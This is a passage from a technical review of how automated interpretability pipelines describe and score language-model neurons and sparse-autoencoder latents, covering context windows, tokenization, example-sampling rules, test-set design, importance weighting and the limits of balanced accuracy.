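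No study has run this test on neurons, so it is unknown whether longer windows would narrow or widen the gap with latents. A neuron like number 704 would probably benefit, but one that fires on half of all tokens might not, because longer windows would also give the explainer many more marked tokens to account for.

### Where the active token sits

In GPT-2, Gemma and similar models, information passes only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the text after an active token cannot have caused the activation. The closer the active token is to the end of a window, the more of that window could have caused the activation.

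In the standard pipeline of Paulo and colleagues, the active token can be anywhere in the 32-token window. If all positions are equally likely, an average of 15.5 tokens precede it, and in a quarter of windows fewer than eight do. Tian and colleagues centre the active token, with ten tokens on each side. When Paulo and colleagues altered latents to study their effect on the model's output, they cut each 64-token passage at the first token where the latent fired, so the active token came last.

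Ending the window at the active token avoids irrelevant text, but the text that follows can be informative. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes Gemma produce words to do with reputation. It fires where such words are likely to come next, and the preceding text has no simple pattern. A window that continued past the active token would often include one of these words, which would make the latent easier to explain. The position of the active token in the window could therefore favour either neurons or latents, depending on which group has more units like this one, but no study has compared positions on both together.

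### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many models use a special token at the start of every sequence. It represents no text, and its activations can differ greatly from those at ordinary tokens. Paulo and colleagues begin each 256-token sequence with this token. For Gemma, they discard its activations because they had learned that the dictionaries were not trained on them.

This precaution matters more for latents than for neurons. Ten million tokens make about 39,000 sequences of 256, so a latent that responded to every sequence start would gain that many firings. The average latent in the larger Gemma dictionary fires only 2,000 to 5,000 times in total, so most of the affected latent's windows would be openings of unrelated texts. A neuron that fires on 3 per cent of tokens has 300,000 other firings, so a random sample of its activating windows would change much less. Top sampling could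 still select too many sequence openings for the neuron if its activation at the first position were unusually high.

The beginning-of-sequence token can also appear in the middle of a window when a pipeline joins several documents into one sequence. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page includes a Gemma 2B latent with a window that runs from a mention of a Toyota Tacoma, across the token, to a "2008 Saab". GPT-4o described the latent as "the beginning of a new text or document". That description may be accurate, but a scorer could apply it reliably only if its windows also showed where documents begin.

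### One string, several tokenizations

The year in that window also illustrates a problem with counting in tokens. The rules for splitting text differ between models, and these are the results for the string "2008":

| Model | Tokens | Number of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2008 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 200, 8 | 2 |
| Gemma | 2, 0, 0, 8 | 4 |

A 32-token window from a table of annual results covers much less text in Gemma than in GPT-2, so two studies that use windows with the same number of tokens may show their explainers different amounts of text.

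Activations are recorded for each token of the model under study, but the explainer and scorer have their own tokenizers. Bills and colleagues listed each token on its own line beside its activation, so if the studied model splits the year 2008 into digits, GPT-4o would receive it as four lines. EleutherAI instead keeps the text continuous and puts delimiters around the active tokens. If a unit fires only on the last digit, the explainer receives "200" followed by a marked "8", which is harder to interpret than a marked year. EleutherAI's method can also mark only the tokens above a chosen fraction of the window's highest activation, which helps with units that fire on many tokens.

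These differences affect token-level scores more than passage-level scores. Suppose a Gemma unit fires on the last digit of a year, its description is "four-digit years", and a 32-token test window contains one year. A scorer that predicts equal activation on all four digits gets a simulation score of only 0.48 for that window. For a similar unit in GPT-2, where the year is one token, the same prediction would score 1. Detection would classify the window correctly in both models. Fuzzing is affected more than detection but less than simulation, because the scorer has to judge marks on pieces of a year that it would not itself separate.

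Listing tokens line by line can cause a line break in the original text to merge with the line breaks of the list. The simulation code may then have to fill in a prediction of zero, which would lower the score of any unit that fires on line breaks, such as one of the latents in the refusal study.

Neurons and latents from the same model share a tokenizer, so comparing them avoids the largest of these distortions. Some could remain if, for example, neurons fire on word fragments more often than latents do, but no study has measured how much tokenization contributes to the gap in their scores. A comparison across models, such as GPT-2 neurons with Gemma latents, mixes the difference between neurons and latents with the difference between the models' tokenizers.

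Lee and colleagues measured the effect of presentation, but only for neurons. The line-by-line list takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, which left little room for longer windows when many explainers had context limits of about 4,000 tokens. They replaced it with ordinary text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as explainer, the mean simulation score for randomly chosen GPT-2 XL neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the scores were 0.121 and 0.124, and the difference was not significant. The new format also left out weak activations, so more natural text may not be the only cause of the gain with GPT-3.5.

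## Which activating passages the explainer sees

A unit may fire thousands or hundreds of thousands of times in a corpus, but the explainer usually reads only 5 to 100 windows of text. The rule researchers use to choose these windows largely determines whether a description covers only the unit's strongest responses or also its weaker ones, which are usually far more common.

### Selection rules

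Suppose a unit has $N$ activating windows, ranked $w_1, \dots, w_N$ by the highest activation in each, and the explainer will read $n$ of them. Most published pipelines use one of these rules:

- Top sampling: take $w_1, \dots, w_n$.
- Random sampling from activating windows: draw $n$ of the $N$ windows, each with the same probability.
- Quantile sampling: cut the ranked list into $q$ groups of equal size and draw $n/q$ windows from each.
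- Sampling from a large top pool: draw $n$ windows at random from $w_1, \dots, w_M$, where $M$ is much larger than $n$.

The pool rule is the same as top sampling when $M = n$ and random sampling when $M = N$. Bills and colleagues used top sampling with five passages. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduced a pool method called MaxAct\*. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes this method as storing a unit's 1,000 strongest examples and drawing 15 of them uniformly.

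The samples can differ greatly. Suppose the hypothetical unit for "fell" fires in 10,000 windows. Its activation is 8 or 9 in 1,500 of them, all market reports, and about 3 in the other 8,500, which report falling temperatures or water levels.

| Rule | Windows shown | Market reports among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Top sampling | 40 | 40 |
| MaxAct\* | 15 | 15 |
| Random sampling from activating windows | 40 | 6 |
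| Quantile sampling with ten groups | 40 | 6 |
| Ten top windows plus five from each quarter of the ranking | 30 | 13 |

An explainer given the first or second sample would probably describe a unit for share prices. Drawing at random from a pool of 1,000 makes no difference here, because the whole pool consists of market reports. Random and quantile sampling should lead to similar descriptions. Both give about six market reports, because each gives every activating window the same chance of selection, 40 in 10,000. Quantile sampling divides the list into groups, which only makes the mix vary less between draws.

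The compromise in the last row, from *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), guarantees that the explainer sees the clearest cases and some weak ones. Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a weighted draw instead. They divide a latent's activations into 20 bins and sample 100 activations, giving each one a weight of $1/n_b^{0.9}$, where $n_b$ is the number of activations in its bin. The total weight of a bin is then $n_b^{0.1}$, so a bin of 10,000 weak activations is only twice as likely to supply the first example as a bin of ten strong ones. If the bins were all the same size, this rule would also be random sampling.

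According to Paulo and colleagues, top sampling tends to give short, specific descriptions that fit the strongest activations but miss much of the rest, while windows from the whole activation range give descriptions that cover more varied cases but sometimes fit the strongest activations less well. They add that if the windows are too varied, the description can become too broad to be useful.

### Three rules on the same latents

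Paulo and colleagues also tested top, random and quantile sampling on more than 500 latents from their larger Gemma 2 9B dictionaries. They otherwise used their standard setup, in which the explainer received 40 windows of 32 tokens and the scorer received 100 activating windows (ten from each decile of activation strength) and 100 non-activating ones. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct was both the explainer and the scorer. The table gives medians over latents.

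| Windows shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile sampling | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Random sampling from activating windows | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Top sampling | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

Quantile and random sampling are nearly tied, as expected. The median score under quantile sampling is higher than under top sampling by 0.04 in fuzzing and 0.02 in detection. Under each rule, the scores of the middle half of the latents span about 0.2. With 500 latents, that spread implies a sampling error of roughly 0.01 in each median, so the fuzzing difference is probably real, but the detection difference is less certain. Paulo and colleagues call the improvement significant, but it is small compared with the differences between latents.

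Larger differences partly cancel out in the overall scores. Descriptions based on top windows are better at rejecting non-activating text but recognise fewer of the activating windows. Accuracy falls towards the lower deciles under all three rules, and it falls fastest under top sampling. If a top-sampled description recognises ten fewer of the 100 activating windows but causes six fewer false alarms, its accuracy drops by only $4/200 = 0.02$, the same as the difference in the medians. As Paulo and colleagues point out, a test that used only the strongest activations would not show that the description recognises fewer activating windows.

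Embedding scores are highest with top sampling (0.70), followed by quantile (0.68) and random sampling (0.66). One likely reason is that this score depends only on how the windows rank by similarity to the description. A window about falling temperatures doesn't fit the description "the verb 'fell' in news about share prices", so a yes-or-no scorer would probably reject it. But it is still closer to the description than a recipe is, and that ranking raises the embedding score.

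Another possible reason is that the small embedding model captures subject matter better than grammar. Paulo and colleagues found a latent for logical operators and conjunctions whose description had a simulation score of 0.73 but an embedding score of 0.43, below chance. Descriptions based on the whole range may more often be about grammar, as in one of the two cases below.

### A latent for "buffer" and a latent for food

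Paulo and colleagues give two examples in which the choice of windows has a large effect, in opposite directions. The first is a latent in layer 8. Given only the latent's strongest activations, the explainer described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects, whether physical, chemical or digital. Given windows from the whole range of activations, it also listed "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the television character. The latent evidently responds to a string of letters at least as much as to the concept.

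The second latent is in layer 32. From the top windows, the explainer described food and events involving food, often with leftovers. From windows across the whole range, it wrote only that the tokens often come before or after prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity.

| Latent | Windows shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Buffer" | top | 0.80 | 0.74 |
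| "Buffer" | whole range | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Food | top | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Food | whole range | 0.57 | 0.54 |

For the "buffer" latent, top sampling left out information that the explainer needed. If the narrow description caused no false alarms, a detection score of 0.74 means that the scorer recognised only 48 of the 100 activating windows and classified the rest, where the latent fired more weakly, as unrelated text.

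The food latent failed for a different reason. The description based on its top windows scored 0.89 on test windows from every decile, so the scorer must have identified at least 78 of the 100 activating windows as being about food. The weak activations therefore followed the same pattern as the strong ones, and a sample from the whole range would have contained it. The explainer didn't find it, perhaps because the weaker windows were less obviously about food and many of the marked tokens were common words. A more capable explainer might have found the pattern in the same 40 windows, but no explainer could have identified "Buffy" from windows that did not include the name.

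Since the errors differ, one could write a description from each sample and keep the one that scores better on further text. For these two latents, that would give an average detection score of 0.91, compared with 0.82 for top sampling alone and 0.74 for the whole range alone. These latents are extreme examples, and Paulo and colleagues don't report how many others resemble each. Judging by the medians, windows from the whole range seem to help slightly more often than they hurt, or to help by a larger amount when they do.

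### How many windows the explainer reads

In the same series of experiments, Paulo and colleagues varied the number of windows. These are again medians over latents.

| Windows shown | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 40 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 60 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Going from 10 to 40 windows raises the fuzzing and detection scores by 0.03 each, about as much as switching from top to quantile sampling. Beyond 40 the scores level off, at least with this explainer. If a study changes both the sampling rule and the number of windows, readers therefore can't tell which change improved the descriptions. Extra windows also may not help equally under each rule. With top sampling, 40 windows for the "fell" unit would all show the same kind of market report.

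Puri and colleagues ran a similar test with MaxAct\* on both kinds of unit, using 1,000 neurons from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 1,000 latents from a dictionary for the same layer. They used different scores from those of Paulo and colleagues. For clarity, a language model writes passages from the description, and the score compares the unit's activations $a_c$ on those passages with its activations $a_n$ on ordinary text:

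$$G = \big|\,2\,P(a_c > a_n) - 1\,\big|.$$

A value of 1 means that the two sets separate completely, and 0 means that they do not separate at all. Responsiveness applies the same formula to existing passages that a language model has sorted by whether they express the described concept. Purity uses these sorted passages to measure how far the unit's strongest activations are confined to passages that express the concept.

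| Units | Examples shown | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 5 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Neurons | 15 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Neurons | 50 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Latents | 5 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Latents | 15 | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Latents | 50 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Using ten times as many examples raises scores by 0.03 to 0.06 for neurons and 0.02 to 0.04 for latents. The number of examples therefore has little effect on how the two compare, and it doesn't change which kind of unit scores higher on any of the three measures. These results are for examples from the top of the activation range. With examples from the whole range, neurons might need more of them than latents do if neurons' weaker activations are more varied.

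Puri and colleagues also found that MaxAct\* described latents better than Neuronpedia did, with clarity of 0.57 against 0.43 and purity of 0.69 against 0.60. The larger pool may not be the reason, because they had also tuned the MaxAct\* prompts with the same evaluation and prepared the text differently.

### Explainers that gather their own evidence

Researchers can let the explainer ask for more examples instead of fixing a rule in advance. In a LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne describe an agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, that does this for latents of Gemma 2 2B. It can request the strongest activations and samples from other quantiles, write its own test sentences, alter the latent to see how the model's output changes, and score a draft description before revising it. They built the agent after checking 50 descriptions from *delphi*, the library of Paulo and colleagues, and judging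 19 inadequate. Seven of the 19 had the wrong scope, which better text windows might fix. Another seven described the text before the active token when the latent was about what the model would write next.

They then compared the agent with *delphi* and with descriptions by human experts on 27 latents.

| Description written by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *delphi* | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
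| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent did not improve the scores. It and *delphi* each had the best average on 13 of the 27 latents, so the two-point difference doesn't suggest that the agent is worse. The lack of improvement is partly because of how the agent worked. In one run, it formed a reasonable hypothesis and then rephrased the description 45 times to try to gain two points, without gathering more evidence. The agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per latent, whereas Paulo and colleagues put the cost of their single-pass descriptions at $200 per million latents, or 0.02 cents each.

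The low human scores are harder to interpret. The experts tried to account for the weaker activations, which make up more than 98 per cent of the total and are much noisier than the strongest ones, as Parkhamchuk and Payne found. They argue that this made the descriptions more accurate but also harder for the scorer to apply. For one latent, *delphi*'s description listed only the phrase "so far" and scored 97.5 per cent on detection. The human description added "thus far" and "to date", named the exact word that activates the latent in each phrase, and scored 59 per cent. The short description can't have missed many activating windows, so the additions covered rare cases at best. A scorer that applied the mention of "to" too literally would also produce many false positives. A description that covers the whole range of activations can therefore score lower even when every detail is correct.

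Other agents start from the top examples and then write their own text to test explanations. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives GPT-5 the ten strongest examples on Neuronpedia and has it propose four explanations. For each one, the system writes a passage that should activate the latent, measures whether it does, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation. The paper compares the resulting descriptions with ones GPT-5 wrote from the top examples in a single pass, using ten latents from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy, the rate at which text written from the description activates the latent, rose in all 12 settings, from an average of 0.30 to 0.59. Predictive accuracy, which is measured on existing text, rose in 11 settings and tied in one, and its average rose from 0.64 to 0.71. The smaller gain in predictive accuracy is probably the better guide to description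 quality, because the system optimises for something very close to generative accuracy.

In one of their examples, GPT-5 described a unit in Qwen3 4B too broadly from its top examples, as detecting English negative contractions ending in "n't". When the agent tried "won't" and "don't", the unit stayed at zero, and it turned out to respond to "can't". The top examples were consistent with both descriptions. The explainer sees only activating windows, so no rule for choosing among them can include the non-activating near misses, such as "won't", that would rule out the broader description.

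Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, built an agent that can either fetch Neuronpedia's examples or insert every token in the vocabulary into a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and record which ones activate the latent. To score a description, they use it to write prompts that should activate the latent and closely related ones that shouldn't. The score is the harmonic mean $2AB/(A+B)$, where $A$ is the share of the first group that activates the latent and $B$ is the share of the second that doesn't. On 100 latents of Gemma 2 2B, their agent scored 91.4 per cent and *SAGE* 78.3. The agent's first drafts scored 82.1, so testing and revision account for 9.3 points of its 13.1-point lead.

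Drafts based on the token templates scored 72.7 per cent, 9.4 points below those based on corpus examples. Up to ten rounds of revision raised the scores to 88.5 and 91.4 per cent, narrowing the gap to 2.9 points. An agent can therefore make up for most of the weakness in its first sample, at least on a score that it can check as it works. Parkhamchuk and Payne found no such gain with *delphi*'s scores, which use ordinary text from the whole range of activations.

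### Neurons at different activation strengths

Top sampling is most misleading for a unit that represents different things at different strengths. Some of the clearest evidence of such neurons comes from image models. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, studied the image classifier ResNet-50. Its neurons are channels, filters that scan the whole image, rather than coordinates of an MLP layer. Neuron 136 responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. Several earlier methods that looked only at the strongest activations missed the dog-like animals entirely. Neuron 140 responds to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

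Weak activations would matter less if they had little effect on the network. To measure this, Oikarinen and Weng set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the impact $I(x)$ on the network's accuracy and loss for each image $x$. With the images ordered from the strongest activation to the weakest, the share of the total impact that comes from the top fraction $\beta$ of the image set $D$ is

$$T(\beta) = \frac{\sum_{i \le \beta |D|} |I(x_{(i)})|}{\sum_{x \in D} |I(x)|}.$$

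| Most strongly activating images | Share of the neuron's total impact |
|---|---|
| top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.26% |
| top 0.2% (100 images) | 1.5% |
| top 2% | 10% |
| top 10% | 31% |
| top 50% | 77% |

A top image has seven to nine times the impact of an average one, but top images are so rare that almost all of the impact comes from the rest. Oikarinen and Weng's method describes a neuron as a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, which it fits to the whole activation range. For ResNet-50 neurons, its predictions on images not used in the fitting correlated with the true activations at 0.38, compared with 0.19 for the best earlier method. The earlier methods gave only one concept per neuron, so some of this gain comes from longer descriptions rather than the wider range.

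It is uncertain how far this carries over to language models, where a neuron may be close to zero on most text. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) offers some evidence that it does. The study masked only the range of activations associated with one class of text, rather than switching off whole neurons in a language model. Accuracy on that class fell by 35 to 96 percentage points, while accuracy on the other classes fell by 13 to 28. If a neuron carried the same information at every strength, masking one range would probably not reduce accuracy on one class so much more than on the others.

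A description can also list several meanings. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) samples a unit's activations at a series of high percentiles, groups the passages by similarity and labels each group separately. For the "fell" unit, this could give one label for share prices and another for temperatures, but only if the sample included both kinds of passage. According to Golimblevskaia and colleagues, PRISM draws from the top 1 per cent of activations, which for this unit would again come only from market reports.

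Golimblevskaia and colleagues consider top sampling especially sensible for neurons, whose activations are often noisy, and prefer sampling from the whole activation range for latents, which are meant to have a single meaning. This is reasonable for someone who wants the most useful description of each unit, but it would be a problem in a comparison, because the neuron descriptions would cover only the strongest activations while the latent descriptions would cover the whole range. A study would have to include the weak activations of neurons to establish whether they are noise. Golimblevskaia and colleagues also report that top sampling can recover only the dominant meaning of a latent that has several, the same failure that Oikarinen and Weng found in image neurons.

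Paulo and colleagues compared the three sampling rules only on latents, so their results do not show how much the choice matters for neurons. Neurons' scores might drop more with top sampling, since their weaker activations are more likely to mean something different from their strongest ones. They might instead drop more with sampling from the whole range, if the windows are so mixed that the explainer gives only empty grammatical descriptions, as it did for the food latent. For latents, the choice of rule changed the median detection score by 0.02. To explain the 0.15 gap between these latents and the best-scoring Gemma neurons, the choice would have to matter several times as much for neurons.

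## Which passages the scorer is tested on

Changing the rule for choosing the explainer's windows moved median scores by a few hundredths. The rule for choosing the test windows can change a score much more, because it determines which mistakes affect the score.

### Top-and-random and random-only scoring

Bills and colleagues tested each description on text that the explainer had not seen. According to Lee and colleagues, the explainer, GPT-4, wrote each description from the five excerpts with the neuron's highest activations. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give the number of top excerpts as 20 in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. The two numbers could both be right if Bills and colleagues kept 20 top excerpts and showed the explainer only five, since testing on unseen top excerpts requires more than those five.

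The scorer was tested on two mixtures of excerpts. Random-only scoring uses excerpts drawn uniformly from all excerpts, whether or not the neuron fires in them. Top-and-random scoring combines random excerpts with some of those that activate the neuron most strongly. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons why random excerpts alone caused trouble. The first is that neurons fire rarely, so a small random sample catches little of their activity. The second is that a neuron with several meanings may have no simple description, and Bills and colleagues wanted to know how well the method would work if someone solved that problem.

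One problem is that the correlation is undefined if a unit doesn't fire anywhere in the test text, because its true activations are all the same. GPT-2's activation function rarely returns exactly zero, so the correlation can nearly always be computed for its neurons. But on text where a neuron is barely active, the correlation measures how well the scorer predicts tiny fluctuations.

Scores were low on random excerpts and somewhat higher on a mixture of top and random excerpts. Neurons in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL averaged 0.147 on the mixture. Bills and colleagues also searched that layer for directions (mixes of neurons), repeatedly adjusting each direction so that its activations correlated better with the scorer's predictions. These directions averaged 0.718. This was an early sign that neurons are not the easiest units to explain, although the search optimised the same kind of score that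 the researchers reported.

Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. Bills and colleagues take such a score to mean that the description accounts for most of the neuron's top-activating behaviour, which is only part of its behaviour. They also published a list of neurons that score high on random text, which Ecosyste.ms' *Automated interpretability* reproduces under the label "possibly monosemantic?". *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the published descriptions by treating each as a prediction of where its neuron fires, and found high error rates even among the best-scoring 0.6 per cent of neurons.

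### Why the mixture raises the correlation

Suppose a scorer can identify which passages activate a unit but not which tokens in those passages activate it. In this invented example, each passage has four tokens.

| Excerpt | True activations | Predicted activations | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 8, 6, 8, 6 | 8, 8, 6, 6 | 0 |
| Random | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Both together | all eight values | all eight values | 0.94 |

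The predictions are useless within each excerpt. When the excerpts are pooled, most of the variation in activation is between passages with a lot of activation and passages with little, and the scorer predicts that difference correctly.

Chen splits the pooled correlation into a part from between excerpts and a part from within them, which amounts to

$$r = r_b\sqrt{s\,\hat s} + r_w\sqrt{(1-s)(1-\hat s)}.$$

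Here $s$ is the share of the variance in true activations that lies between excerpts, and $\hat s$ is the same share for the predictions. The correlation between the true and predicted excerpt means is $r_b$, and $r_w$ is the correlation between true and predicted activations after subtracting each excerpt's mean from its tokens' values. In the example, $r_w = 0$, $r_b = 1$ and both shares are 0.944, so the whole score comes from the between-excerpt term.

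Chen applied this to 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's published data, where GPT-4's simulations had an average top-and-random score of 0.160. A predictor given only each excerpt's true mean activation scored 0.288. OpenAI's files list the top excerpts first, and a rule that predicted activity throughout the first five excerpts and none elsewhere scored 0.227 without using the description. Chen picked this rule after seeing the data. The result means that an average of 0.16 is no evidence that the descriptions help to locate the active tokens, though it doesn't mean that GPT-4 exploited the order.

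The mixture can inflate scores only to a limited extent, because the between-excerpt term can't exceed $\sqrt{s}$, which averaged 0.288 for these neurons. Sorting excerpts correctly therefore couldn't produce a high average score alone. A unit that stays active through whole passages has a larger $s$, so the mixture can inflate its score more.

The choice of test passages has affected a comparison between learned features and other directions. The LessWrong post *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* reran OpenAI's procedure on 40 to 150 units of each kind and reported scores for top fragments, random fragments and the two combined. According to a summary of that work, *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, the learned features in the residual stream beat every alternative on the top fragments and on the random fragments, but not on the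 two combined. The suggested reason is that activations along a certain direction in the residual stream stay high across an entire fragment. GPT-4's descriptions could separate top fragments from random ones but did not explain the variation inside a fragment.

### Weighting back to the whole corpus

A sample with too many strong activations can still give an unbiased estimate for the whole corpus if each window counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. Let $h_i$ be the quantity of interest for window $i$, such as 1 if the scorer classifies it correctly and 0 if not. With $N$ windows, uniform sampling would pick each with probability $p_i = 1/N$. If researchers instead make $n$ draws with probabilities $q_i$, they can estimate the corpus average as

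$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}} \frac{p_i}{q_i}\,h_i.$$

A window that is ten times as likely to be selected as it would be under uniform sampling gets a tenth of the weight. The expected value of each weighted term is $\sum_i q_i \frac{p_i}{q_i} h_i = \sum_i p_i h_i$, which is the average over all windows. For a correlation, the same weights are used in the means, variances and covariance. If the top excerpt in the eight-token example represents one excerpt in a thousand and the random excerpt represents the other 999, the weighted correlation is 0.14 instead of 0.94.

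Weighting works only if every window has some chance of being selected, so it cannot correct a test that uses only the top windows. Bricken and colleagues used this kind of weighting when they compared neurons with latents.

The price is a noisier estimate. Its variance is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_i \frac{p_i^2 h_i^2}{q_i} - \mu^2\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the true average, and a window with a small $q_i$ can contribute a great deal. Suppose a test always includes the top five of 60,000 excerpts and adds five drawn at random from the other 59,995. Each top excerpt then stands only for itself, while each random one stands for 11,999 excerpts. The weighted result depends almost entirely on five random excerpts, in which the unit may never fire, so weighting a top-and-random test practically turns it back into a random-only test.

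Sampling passages from several bands of activation strength works better, because it covers the middle of the range and the size of each band is known. For each neuron, OpenAI's public data include the top excerpts, random samples from several quantiles, and a completely random sample, so anyone could compute an estimate this way for the neurons of GPT-2 XL.

Small tests are noisy even without weights. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, van der Ben and colleagues attribute 59 per cent of the total variance to the random draw of activating examples and less than 7 per cent to the type of autoencoder. Selecting units by score therefore brings in some that scored high by chance. Lee and colleagues picked neurons whose published scores exceeded 0.35, had GPT-4 describe them again with the original prompt, and got an average score of 0.23. They used GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 as the scorer, which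 may explain part of the drop.

### Importance sampling with human raters

If researchers can guess which inputs will contribute most to a score, they can sample those more often and reduce the variance of their estimate. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026) developed this approach in *Beyond Top Activations*, where people judge descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. Their score is the correlation, over all images, between a neuron's activation $a_i$ and a label $c_i$ for whether image $i$ shows the described concept. Labelling 50,000 images for one neuron and description would cost about $600. Most concepts are rare, so a small uniform sample might contain no examples.

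The variance is lowest when the chance of picking an image is proportional to $|\bar a_i\,\bar c_i|$, the product of the standardised activation and label. The labels are unknown until people provide them, so the researchers substitute guesses from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. They mix 80% of this distribution with 20% uniform sampling. Every image therefore has at least a fifth of the chance it would have under uniform sampling, so no weight can exceed five.

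To test the method, they described each of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of ResNet-50 by the best-fitting category in the image labels, so they knew the true correlation. The table gives the average relative error of estimates from 180 images. The first column shows how well SigLIP recognises the concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| SigLIP's accuracy (AUC) | Neurons | Error, uniform sampling | Error, guided sampling |
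|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.6 | 217 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| above 0.99 | 1,059 | 0.68 | 0.09 |

Averaged over all the neurons, the error falls from 0.55 to 0.18. Guided sampling reaches the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirteenth of the images. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave the wrong answer about 23 per cent of the time, and combining their answers with a Bayesian method also cut the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of three.

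The main study covered 100 neurons from ResNet-50 and 100 MLP neurons from a vision transformer, ViT-B-16. Three people rated each of 180 images for every neuron and description, at a total cost of $2,160. Linear Explanations, the method that Oikarinen and Weng fit to the whole activation range, had the highest average correlation, at 0.21. CLIP-Dissect was second, at 0.15. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use language models and focus on strongly activating images, averaged 0.11 and 0.10.

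SigLIP may have helped Linear Explanations win, because it supplied both the labels that the method learned from and the starting probabilities that the researchers combined with the human ratings. When they used the same starting probability for every image, the method's lead over CLIP-Dissect shrank to 0.02 on ResNet-50 and 0.01 on ViT-B-16, and was not statistically significant on either network. Its lead over the two language-model methods remained significant on both. The evidence against focusing on a neuron's strongest activations therefore doesn't depend on SigLIP's starting probabilities.

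The study included no dictionary latents. In their supplement, Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that language-model methods might do better on latents, because latents are closer to having a single meaning and top inputs may be enough to describe them. If so, tests that use only top inputs would understate the advantage of latents over neurons, since they would leave out the activations that neuron descriptions get wrong. The sampling method should carry over to text. It doesn't need a counterpart to SigLIP, because sampling in proportion to the squared activation, again mixed with uniform sampling, also greatly reduced the error.

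### Two descriptions that top windows cannot separate

Detection has the same problem in a simpler form. Suppose two descriptions both fit all of a unit's strongest windows, but one fits 90 per cent of all its activating windows and the other only 10 per cent. With either description, the scorer correctly rejects 98 per cent of the non-activating windows. The balanced accuracies are:

| Description | Activating windows from the top only | Activating windows from the whole range |
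|---|---|---|
| Fits 90% | (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99 | (0.90 + 0.98)/2 = 0.94 |
| Fits 10% | (1.00 + 0.98)/2 = 0.99 | (0.10 + 0.98)/2 = 0.54 |

A larger test using only top windows would not distinguish the two descriptions, because both are right about every top window. Ten activating windows from the whole range would nearly always be enough, since the scorer would recognise about nine with one description and about one with the other. Keeping the test small is therefore a poor reason to use only top windows.

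Some recent work still tests the scorer on only the strongest activations. Van der Ben and colleagues computed detection scores from top-activating passages and random negatives, whereas Paulo and colleagues took ten activating windows from each decile. If neurons' weaker activations differ in meaning from their strongest ones more often than latents' do, testing on only the strongest would favour neurons. A unit with the same meaning at every activation strength should score similarly under both designs.

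### What a balanced test hides

Balanced accuracy gives activating and non-activating windows equal weight, however rarely the unit fires. In ordinary text the proportions are far from equal. Let $\pi$ be the share of windows in which the unit fires, $R$ the share of those that the scorer recognises (the recall), and $F$ the share of the other windows on which it raises a false alarm. The share of its positive answers that are correct is the precision:

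$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Take two units whose descriptions do equally well, with a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent.

| Windows in which the unit fires | Balanced accuracy | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.94 | 12% |
| 30% | 0.94 | 95% |

In a million windows, the rare unit fires in 3,000, and the scorer finds 2,700 of them. It also wrongly flags 19,940 of the other 997,000. If someone used the description to search a corpus, about seven out of eight matching passages would not activate the unit.

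A standard test can barely measure the rare unit's precision. With 100 activating and 100 non-activating windows, each non-activating window represents 9,970 in the corpus. The estimated precision is therefore 100 per cent with no false alarms, 21 per cent with one, and 12 per cent with two. If the scorer's actual false-alarm rate is 2 per cent, about 13 per cent of such tests will contain no false alarms. A precision of 95 per cent would require no more than one false alarm in about 7,000 non-activating windows, and a test with only 100 can't establish a rate that low.

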